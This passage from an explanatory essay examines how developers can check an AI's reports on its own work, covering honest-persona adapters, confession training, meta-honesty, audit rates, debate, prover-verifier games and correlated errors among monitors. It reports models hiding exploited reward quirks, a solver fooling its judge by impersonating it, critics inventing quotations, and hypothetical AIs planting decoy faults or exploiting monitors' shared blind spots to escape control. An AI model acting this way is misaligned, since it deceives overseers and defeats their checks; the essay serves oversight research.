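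Behaviour also leaked in the other direction, as training the persona to be honest made the ordinary assistant more honest. That is welcome, but it suggests that rewarding dishonest answers in training could also make a channel dishonest even if developers thought they had isolated it.

A simpler change of setting also made models fairly honest about their lies. When the researchers quoted a model's statements back to it as a transcript and asked which were false, the AUROC averaged 0.82, even though some of the models had learned to tell those lies. Honesty training and the honest-only prompt raised it to 0.88. Wang and colleagues see this as some evidence that models do not easily learn to keep up a lie across contexts, though they did not try hard to build a model that would.

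In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) separated the two voices more firmly by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. With the adapter off, the original model answers the user as usual. The developers then switch the adapter on and ask for a review of that answer, ending in a pass or a fail. They delete the review before the conversation continues, so the original model never sees it.

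The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Like the earlier chocolate-recipe model, it had learned in training to exploit quirks that researchers had invented and never to admit it. When it reviewed its own answers without the adapter, it approved all of the bad ones. With the adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the good ones. Many of the reviews named the invented quirk. A second version, which had seen no training examples about exploiting rewards, reached the same overall accuracy.

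An ordinary Llama model with no information about the quirks flagged 46.1% of the same bad answers from the text alone, so some of this success required no inside knowledge. The other 50 percentage points are better evidence that the persona could use what the model had learned, though the researchers accept that it probably also relied on some surface clues. They also trained each version only once, tried two to four wordings of the request, and reported results for the best one.

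Dietz and colleagues asked for a verdict on one answer at a time, while Wang and colleagues, who made the least progress on a model with a hidden goal, asked a different model open questions about its aims. The adapter's results therefore don't show that it solved the problem Wang and colleagues faced. The persona also did very badly at detecting made-up statistics unless it was trained specifically for this, perhaps because a model may not detect that it is inventing a figure. An automated attacker that targeted the persona directly got it to pass a harmful answer after about four attempts on average. Adding "I note I am being jailbroken" to the request protected one model through 50 further attempts but did not help another.

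The verdicts were less reliable than the reviews. In many cases the persona described the exploit accurately, argued that it was legitimate this time, and passed the answer. A developer who looked only at the verdict would miss the admission in the review.

### Admissions that nobody rewards

A model that has learned to admit failure may stop doing so after further training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* using a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to say so when its solution failed. They then trained it with a reward that depended only on solving the puzzle, and repeated this second stage 20 times with different random seeds.

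The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, and their rates of admitting failure ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The average admission rate was 62.8%, not far below the 67.7% before this training. Ten models ended above 67.7% and ten below, so the reward had left admissions to chance rather than teaching the models to conceal failure.

Tiny differences were enough to change how often the models admitted failure. In one experiment, the researchers changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, which should affect nothing except rounding, yet the admission rate varied from 18.6% to 84.8%. The layout of the page could also matter more than evidence of failure. When the researchers inserted the blank line that normally came before a report, the models admitted failure more often and more consistently. Telling them as well that a checker had found the answer wrong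 did not make them any more consistent.

Feng and colleagues then trained models to use a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency after retraining ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, all 20 models followed the rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. A behavior tied to a clear condition seems much more likely to survive than one without such a condition. However, the models were small and had no incentive to avoid the phrase. An admission may be harder to preserve if concealing the fault increases the model's reward.

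These results support rewarding confessions directly, as OpenAI does, rather than hoping that honesty will persist by itself. They also mean that a channel that worked after one round of training needs to be tested again after the next. Feng and colleagues stabilised the admissions by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on puzzles it had failed, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

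### A narrow promise without exceptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case for a narrow rule between people in *Meta-Honesty*. He starts from the problem that most honest people would lie to protect a fugitive from persecution, so they can't truthfully promise never to lie. He proposes that they instead promise to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, which still allows some lies, and, if somebody asks under this code, to be absolutely honest about the circumstances in which they would lie.

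A listener who knows the exceptions can learn a lot from an ordinary answer. If Yudkowsky says he spent last night at home, he was not at the cinema, because he would not lie about that. But he could have been hiding someone from the police, which he might lie about. He warns that the code does not permit people to lie just because they are open about it, and that they should be willing to defend each exception in public.

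Yudkowsky also suggests that a strict code makes a person easier to believe, because the listener has to ask whether the speaker would break a code they care about deeply, not just whether they would tell an ordinary lie. An AI's narrow promise could have a similar advantage. If developers expect a model to lie in 2% of its answers, they learn little from catching it once, but a single lie in a channel where it has promised not to lie shows that the promise is false. A promise that covers few statements is also easier to keep and to check.

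Developers could test an AI's meta-honesty by asking it when it would misreport its work, then staging some of the situations in which it said it would tell the truth. If it lied in any of them, that would show it had misdescribed itself, by mistake or on purpose. A truthful answer would be weaker evidence, since the model might have recognised the test.

The wording of the promise also matters. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to Yudkowsky, observes that words can mean different things in different contexts, which is a problem for any rule against literal falsehood. A model could obey such a rule and still write a report that lists everything it finished and omits what it skipped. Confessions partly guard against this by requiring the model to list every objective before judging its work.

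Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that developers constantly test models in invented situations, so a model would have good reason to doubt a genuine offer. It suggests that developers choose a special string of characters and never deceive a model when that string is present. They could still use falsehoods in tests when the string is absent. This is meant to make bargains possible, such as paying a model to reveal that its goals conflict with its developers'.

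Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* describes how a company might keep such a promise. Only designated staff could put a statement between the honesty tags. The company would filter the tags out of users' messages, log each authorised use, publish a quarterly compliance report and protect whistleblowers. The draft states two exceptions in advance. Text from the first stage of training may show the tags next to false statements, and the company may test certain models with false tagged statements if it has trained them to expect this. As in Yudkowsky's code, a promise with known exceptions can still be reliable outside them.

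A promise from an AI would need at least as much support, because a deceptive model would make the same promise as an honest one. Developers would have to specify exactly when the promise applies and ensure that training never rewards a falsehood in those situations. They would have to stop users and other programs from overriding it, as a single instruction did in the reproduction with Qwen3-8B. They would also have to publish a record of checked answers, including failures, from cases where the model could have gained by lying, and compile a new record after each retraining.

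Even then, a model might have a strong reason to break its word. Developers can make sure an admission doesn't reduce the model's reward, but they are unlikely to agree to ignore what it admits. Redwood Research's proposed bargains could help, because a model that trusted its developers to compensate it would have less to lose by telling the truth. This would work only if the developers were willing to give the model something it wants.

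## What is a doubtful report worth when its claims can be checked?

A report from a source that sometimes lies can still change what people should believe. Bayes' rule, used earlier to update a listener's trust in an adviser, can also be used to calculate how much their beliefs should change.

Suppose that 10% of an AI's tasks have a fault, its miss rate is 5%, and its false-admission rate is 1%. In 1,000 tasks, 100 have a fault and 900 don't. The AI admits 95 of the faults and reports 9 that don't exist, so 95 of its 104 admissions (91%) are correct. It gives assurances in the other 896 tasks, of which only 5 (0.6%) have a fault. If the miss rate rises, the error rate grows by a much larger factor for assurances than for admissions.

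| Miss rate | Chance of a fault after an admission | Chance of a fault after an assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 53% | 9.2% |

When an AI conceals half its faults, its admissions are still strong evidence of a fault, but its assurances are only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An admission multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-admission rate. If the false-admission rate is 1%, this factor falls from 95 to 50 when the miss rate rises from 5% to 50%, which is still large. An assurance multiplies the odds by miss rate ÷ (1 − false-admission rate), which rises from about a twentieth to about a half. People can trust an admission because the AI seldom makes one when nothing is wrong, and concealing real faults doesn't change that, but they can trust an assurance only if the AI seldom gives one when something is wrong.

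The AI's admissions save staff a lot of work. At a miss rate of 50%, staff who check all 59 admissions will find 50 faults, compared with about 6 if they check 59 tasks at random. The other 50 faults remain among the 941 tasks for which the AI gave an assurance.

### When the alarm fails

All of this depends on a low false-admission rate. An AI seeking approval has little reason to invent faults, but one trying to keep its overseers busy does. If the half-honest AI also reported faults in 450 of the 900 sound tasks, only 10% of its admissions would be correct. Staff with time for 59 investigations would then find about 6 faults, no more than if they picked tasks at random. A deceptive AI could misdirect them with less effort by planting one plausible fault far from the one it is hiding. Training could also raise the false-admission rate without the model planning it, for example if a judge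 gives higher scores to long confessions.

An AI also can't admit a fault it doesn't know about. If it knows of a share k of its faults and admits a share h of those, its miss rate is 1 − k × h. A perfectly honest AI that knows of 60% of its faults therefore has a miss rate of 40%. In the example, a 4.3% chance of a fault remains after this AI gives its assurance, and more honesty can't lower that chance.

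Like the earlier selective liar, the AI may also admit only the faults that matter least. Suppose 2 of the 100 faults are critical, and the AI hides both while admitting 50 of the others. Before anyone reads a report, the chance of a critical fault in a given task is 0.20%. After an assurance, it rises very slightly to 2 in 941, or 0.21%, because the admissions removed only tasks without critical faults from the total.

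### Claims that point to evidence

An AI might report that line 212 of a program deletes the old backup before confirming that the new one works. A reviewer can check this by reading the line. The AI's honesty then no longer matters for this claim, because the reviewer is relying on the program itself. The report was valuable because the reviewer learned from it where to look.

A pointer to a possible fault in a program can be worth having even from a very unreliable source. If reading the whole program takes 100 hours and checking one pointer takes six minutes, a reviewer will find a real fault about once an hour even when nine pointers in ten are wrong.

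The assurance "There is nothing else wrong" doesn't point the reviewer to any part of the work. Suppose the half-honest AI gives this assurance, and the reviewer searches a fifth of the work and finds nothing. If a fault is equally likely to be anywhere in the work and the reviewer would recognise it, the chance that there is one falls only from 5.3% to 4.3%. The reviewer would have to search 90% of the work and find nothing to lower the chance to 0.6%, which is what it would be without any search if the more honest AI had given the assurance.

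Most admissions are easier to check than most assurances, but an admission such as "I could have tried harder" is hard to verify, and a log can confirm or refute the assurance "All 300 tests passed" if the AI couldn't edit the log. A mathematical proof turns a claim about infinitely many numbers into a finite list of steps that a reader or a program can check. Developers can therefore make some assurances checkable by asking for them in a different form. They can't do this for a claim such as "I have no hidden goals", because nobody yet knows what a complete proof of it would look like.

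### When silence counts against the speaker

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a speaker who can hide evidence but can't fake it. A salesman on commission has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

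For example, suppose products are graded from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, all equally likely, and every seller has a certificate that proves the true grade. If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect a grade of 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or more would show their certificates. Buyers would then expect an average of 3 from the silent sellers, so those with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. The average among those still silent would fall to 2, then to 1.5, until only sellers with a 1, who have nothing to gain by showing theirs, stayed silent. Similarly, if an AI required to attach its test log left it out, its overseers should assume that the log was bad.

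The reasoning fails if the speaker might have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose half the sellers never received a certificate, whatever their product's grade. Buyers can't assume these sellers have the worst products, so sellers with grades from 1 to 4 can hide among them. A silent seller's product is now worth about 4.6 on average, so a seller with a 5 still shows the certificate but one with a 4 does not. An AI that could plausibly say a log was never made can hide in the same way. Developers can prevent this by having software outside the AI's control record every task, so that a missing log is always suspicious. They also have to know which evidence to ask for, because they can't conclude anything from silence about a test they didn't know existed.

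Most reports fall between evidence that can't be faked and talk in which lying has no downside. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studies the range between the models of Milgrom and of Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*), where speakers can't lie at all, and models where they can lie without consequence. In this range, a bigger lie is worse for the speaker, perhaps because of random audits, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

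In the equilibria Kartik examines, almost every speaker exaggerates. Listeners expect this and discount the claims, so a speaker who told the truth would seem worse than they are. Speakers with poor news still reveal how poor it is, because each sends a different message. Those with the best news reach the limit of what they can claim, so they make the same top claims as others whose news is less good. This happens however strong the disincentive to lie is, although the group at the top shrinks as the disincentive grows. For an AI reporting on its work, "nothing is wrong" is the top claim. Systems with flawless work and systems with merely decent work would both make it, which is another reason to expect assurances to be less informative than admissions.

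### Which reports to check

If checking is expensive, people need to choose which reports to check. In Robert Townsend's classic 1979 model of lending, only the borrower can see how well a business has done, unless the lender pays for an audit. The best contract in the basic version is an ordinary loan. The lender audits only borrowers who say they can't repay in full, because that is the claim a dishonest borrower would want to make, and then takes what is there. A borrower who repays in full isn't audited, because the lender has no claim to the remaining profits.

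A deceptive borrower would report bad news, whereas a deceptive AI seeking approval would usually report good news. If checks focus on the claims a deceiver would make, most of the effort, including the demanding audits, should go to an AI's assurances, even though its admissions are much easier to check. Admissions still deserve a quick look because they lead straight to faults.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman studied a related problem in which several people want the same thing, such as a budget, and each knows privately how much good they would do with it. The person in charge can't charge them for it but can pay to check what they say. Under the best procedure, nobody gains by exaggerating. One candidate is the favourite and gets the budget unchecked unless someone else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a set threshold. If one does, the person in charge checks whichever candidate's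 claim is highest after subtracting that cost, and gives that candidate the budget if the claim is true.

Developers choosing between a familiar plan and several that an AI recommends could similarly follow the familiar plan by default and ignore claims of small improvements, which aren't worth the effort of checking. If the AI claimed that another plan was much better, they would check that claim before acting on it. An adviser they doubt can then still bring them large gains. This works only if a check reveals the truth, and it might not for the AI's most ambitious plans.

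### How often to check

The earlier inequality for when a deceiver lies also shows how often people need to check. Suppose an AI has no scruples, gains g from an undetected lie and loses L if someone catches it. If people check a share p of its reports, and a check always exposes a lie, lying pays only while (1 − p) × g is greater than p × L. It stops paying when

p > g / (g + L)

If g is 1 and L is 4, people need to check just over 20% of reports to deter lying. If g is 100 and L is still 4, they need to check more than 96%. Checking all reports at the same rate will therefore waste effort on small matters or fail to deter lies about large ones.

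An AI that values honesty for its own sake needs less auditing when it has little to gain from lying. If it values honesty at 0.5, the required audit rate falls from 20% to 10% for the small lie but stays at about 96% for the large one. Partial honesty of this kind would save developers a lot of routine auditing, but almost none of the auditing they care about most.

Developers may also raise g without meaning to. If they penalise an AI for faults it admits, it can avoid the penalty by hiding them. With a penalty of 1 for a fault and a further 4 for lying about it, developers have to check 20% of reports to deter lying. If admitting a fault carries no penalty, as confession training tries to ensure, this reason to lie disappears and even rare checks are enough.

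Reviewers also miss some lies. A reviewer who recognises only half of the lies in the reports they check needs to check 40% of reports to deter the small lie. Even checking every report would not deter the large lie unless the penalty also rose. With g at 100 and every report checked, the penalty L must exceed 11 if reviewers recognise 90% of lies, 100 if they recognise half, and 900 if they recognise a tenth. Deterring subtle lies therefore takes much heavier penalties than deterring crude ones.

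The cost of deceiving can come from within the deceiver. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, give an example that also shows the limits of such costs. To apply this to an AI that wants approval for its work, suppose the work is good one time in three, and reviewers approve it only if they think it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the AI loses nothing by deceiving them, it will always call its work good, so they ignore it and approve nothing. If it loses as much by deceiving them as it gains from approval, it can tell the truth and be believed, and it wins approval one time in three.

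If the penalty for deception is infinite, the AI can do even better. Eilat and Neeman define deception only as a departure from what listeners expect, so the AI could avoid it by announcing that it will label all of its good work and half of its bad work as "good", and then keeping to that policy. Reviewers who hear "good" would know that the work is exactly 50% likely to be good, and they would approve it. The AI would win approval two times in three, while the reviewers would make the wrong decision as often as if they had approved nothing. Punishing an AI for breaking its reporting policy is therefore of little use if the AI chooses the policy, so developers need to decide what a report must contain.

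### What could deter a decisive lie?

The audit rule assumes that someone can impose the loss after catching the lie. A lie that let an AI escape its developers' control, or hide a flaw until the damage was irreversible, might leave nobody able to impose it. L is then zero in practice, and the rule requires a check that is certain to succeed. An audit a month later would not deter such lies, so the check has to come before anyone acts on the report.

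Even then, the loss is limited, because developers can take away only what the AI has and values. If honest service is worth V to the AI and a check before acting catches 90% of lies, the threat of losing V deters only lies worth less than 9V. Rewarding honest service would raise V, but a lie that decided whether the AI achieved its goal could easily be worth more to it than any reward developers would agree to.

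The remedy described earlier, capping how much depends on any one report, would lower g instead. But some decisions, such as whether to switch on a system that could defeat its overseers, can't be split into smaller ones. For those, people would need evidence that doesn't rely on the risk of detection to keep the AI honest.

The audit rule doesn't apply to a model that lies out of habit, but checking half of its reports still catches about half of its detectable lies.

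### Giving someone a reason to find the fault

An assurance such as "there is nothing else wrong" is easier to test if a capable critic tries to prove it false. A reviewer can check any specific fault the critic names. If the critic has good reason to find a fault and doesn't, that is some evidence for the assurance. Irving and colleagues used this idea in debate, a method they proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human or a weaker AI judge. Debate depends on a lie being harder to defend than to expose.

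Two recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while the single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each, one arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily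 be due to chance.

The gain is encouraging, but people still did only 7.6 points better than a coin toss. They started below 50%, so just making them less sure of their first answer would also have improved their accuracy somewhat. In the pooled debate results, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. These debates tested persuasion more than checking, because the debaters exchanged arguments of at most 100 words and had no special access to the true answer.

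AI judges gave less consistent results. In the COVID-19 study, models playing people with particular backgrounds judged debates more accurately than the human participants (78.5% against 70.1%). When Carro and colleagues used models as judges without giving them any prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. A judge that already gets most answers right has less room to improve, and a debate can still lead it to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

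### Do judges check what the critic says?

Code and logic puzzles are closer to the work an AI might report on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution, another acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment covered five pairs of stronger and weaker models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. It compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

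With three of the pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from catching wrong solutions, which the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often. They rejected right ones about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. On the programming problems, a second adviser that only argued for its own solution did not provide the same benefit.

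The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. Elasky and colleagues found two reasons for this. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked solutions less often when they had a critic. In one pair, the judge did its own verification in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the disagreement instead of testing each side's claims. In the pairs that benefited from a critic, the judges did their own verification in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached with one.

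Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed together, so nobody can say which mattered more. The result still suggests that, before relying on a critic, developers could measure whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge really checks its claims. The critics' mistakes also followed the pattern of the half-honest AI. They mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented objections to right ones, so their objections were worth more than their approval.

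### What happens when training rewards winning

A critic trained to win may lose that useful habit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and received more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received whatever reward the solver didn't. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in either kind of training.

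Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the right answers for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. With the critic, accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more than the two extra points because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

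The critic's behaviour is less reassuring. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned it no reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply partly offset this. In early trials with no length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do. Their limits of up to 150 words may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

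This is the distracting false admission in another form. Once a critic objects to everything, an objection no longer distinguishes bad work from good, and its only value is the evidence it points to. A judge can still use such a critic if it can check that evidence, but may otherwise be better off without it. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it was on. The critic learned slowly because the weaker judge was hard to convince, although a similar model had no trouble learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

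### Arguments that a weaker reader can check

Prover-verifier games train one model, the prover, to write solutions that are easy to check, while a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell which are correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines checkability by two conditions. Completeness means that the verifier accepts every correct solution the prover gives. Soundness means that it rejects every wrong solution, including any that a hostile prover could devise. A half-honest AI's assurance lacks soundness. If soundness held, people could accept any solution that passed, whether or not its author was honest.

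In earlier work by Kirchner and colleagues, training a model to be easy to check as well as correct lowered its accuracy. It solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. They called the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee avoid most of it by splitting the work between a solver, which learns to get the answer right, and a translator, which rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. During training, a "sneaky" translator tries to make wrong answers convincing so that the verifier learns to resist them. In their test, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a single prover trained with roughly the earlier method reached 22.3%.

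They also prove that when the game reaches equilibrium, the translator is faithful to the solver and both conditions hold, but real training only approximates an equilibrium. In the experiment, the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing falsehoods in the second round than in the first. This shows that the verifier had become harder to fool, but not that it was sound. The models were also small and several years old, and no people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the translations are easier for a human to check. The verifier learned from problems with known answers. To train one to check an AI's reports on its own conduct, developers would have to create such examples by planting faults, and the verifier might not recognise the fault that a capable model would choose to hide.

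## Does asking again, or asking other models, make up for imperfect honesty?

Checking a report against the evidence takes work, and a claim such as "I have no hidden goals" comes with no evidence to check. Asking the question again is much easier. If a model tells the truth half the time and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that ten answers are all lies is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the chance that at least one is honest is about 99.9%.

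Asking again doesn't help if a model always lies about the same topics. A model that always lies about half of all topics and never about the rest has an average honesty of 50%, but asking it ten questions on one topic is no more useful than asking one. Real models probably fall somewhere between this and lying at random. If a model always lies about a fifth of topics and answers the others honestly half the time, ten questions per topic produce at least one honest answer on about 80% of topics, and a thousand questions do no better. The deceptive answers that Yuan and colleagues found often changed when they asked again, which is a good sign for repeated questioning. But a model that deceives in pursuit of a goal would probably lie most consistently about the topics most important to that goal.

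Someone who gets one honest answer out of ten also has to work out which one it is. Going by the majority helps only if the model is honest more often than not. With eleven independent answers to a yes-or-no question, a model that is honest 60% of the time gives an honest majority 75% of the time. If it is honest 40% of the time, the majority is honest only 25% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single answer.

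### One honest answer in four

Wang and colleagues used prompts that encourage honesty and measured how often at least one of several answers to the same question was honest. In four of their five settings, at least one of four prompted answers was honest more often than a single answer was from a model trained to be honest. The exception was the model that obeyed instructions in cipher and denied knowing about them.

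In the hidden-goal setting, the best trained version was honest in a single answer 36% of the time, and four answers from prompting alone included an honest one about as often. Prompting alone made 10% of single answers honest, so four independent answers would include an honest one 34% of the time. This fits random variation between answers better than a settled policy of denial, although the two prompting results may come from different prompts.

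The comparison assumes that someone can recognise the honest answer. Wang and colleagues imagine an auditor who asks a model 32 times whether it has hidden goals. If 31 answers are bland assurances and one is a confession, the confession is useful because it names something to test. One confession, from a model they had trained and prompted to be honest, listed adding chocolate to recipes, giving countries' populations where they were irrelevant, and urging people to vote whenever politics came up. An auditor could ask for fifty recipes and count the ones with chocolate. If the model had confessed only to wanting to seem helpful, the auditor could not have told whether that answer or the other 31 were true.

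Repeated questions also produce more false admissions. If an innocent model falsely admits to a hidden goal in 1% of its answers, the chance of at least one false admission in 32 answers is 28%. At 5%, it is 81%. An auditor who treated any confession as proof would eventually condemn almost every model. Repeated questioning is therefore an easy way to find leads, but it gives little assurance to someone who can't test what the model says.

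### Three checks with a shared blind spot

Developers can also combine different checks, such as a second copy of the model, another company's model and a probe that reads internal signals. Suppose each of the three misses 5% of faults. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same fault is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 = 0.0125%

or one fault in 8,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats all three at once. For example, they may all rely on a log that leaves out the same event. The shared cause lets through 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of faults. The other misses, 4.5% for each check, remain independent and coincide in 0.045³, or about 0.009%, of cases. Together the checks miss about 0.51% of faults, or one in 200, which is some 40 times worse.

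Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, a common-cause model that K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most widely used of its kind. Beta (β) is the share of one component's failures that come from a common cause. For n checks that each miss a share q of faults,

joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term does not depend on n, so adding more checks of the same kind cannot reduce it.

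| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% |

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist that gives sensors a β between 1% and 10%. With three checks, a β of 1% would lower the joint miss rate to 0.06%, while a β of 50% would raise it to 2.5%. The standard's range may be far too low for language models, and it is uncertain even for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary and some of its questions are ambiguous.

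The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause defeats all three checks, since some causes might defeat only two. It is much too optimistic about a deceptive AI. Two pressure sensors may fail together because solids have blocked the pipe that feeds them both, but the timing of the blockage is accidental. An AI that knew which faults all three checks overlook could deliberately introduce one of them. The checks would then miss it almost every time, so the average of 0.51% would be irrelevant.

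Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly objects to 5% of sound work and a single objection stops the work, they stop about 14% of sound work, assuming their false alarms are independent. Requiring two objections lowers this to 0.7%, but raises the share of faults that get through from 0.51% to about 1.1%, since a fault now passes if any two checks miss it.

### Twenty-seven programs

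Software engineers once had similar hopes for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered their questions by email to avoid giving accidental hints. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million new cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

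Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would have produced. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

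Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch most individual slips, so the remaining faults tend to come from common misconceptions. Something similar could happen with lies. If graders at several companies overlook the same kinds of lie, training will leave those lies in all of the companies' models.

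Voting still helped substantially. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million cases. The published counts imply that in a randomly chosen group of three, two or more would fail together about 37 times in a million, so a majority vote would reduce failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. Knight and Leveson conclude that such systems may be less reliable than theory predicts, but not that they are useless. They also caution that they studied a single problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

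### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models probably have more in common than the students did, because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, which covered 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance, since question writers include wrong answers that look right. But a few pairs were strikingly alike, including a model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection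 between the two.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.4% of the time. If instead they are both wrong on 5% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an agreed answer is wrong about 3.4% of the time. That is still lower than the 10% error rate of one model alone, but about eight times higher than if their errors were independent.

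More accurate pairs of models also agreed more often when they were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that make errors independently score 0 for similarity. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and using a different kind of network did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

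Similarity also affects how models judge one another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of others without an answer key, all nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% compared with 41%). A judge that shares a false belief with the model it is judging will mark the false answer as correct.

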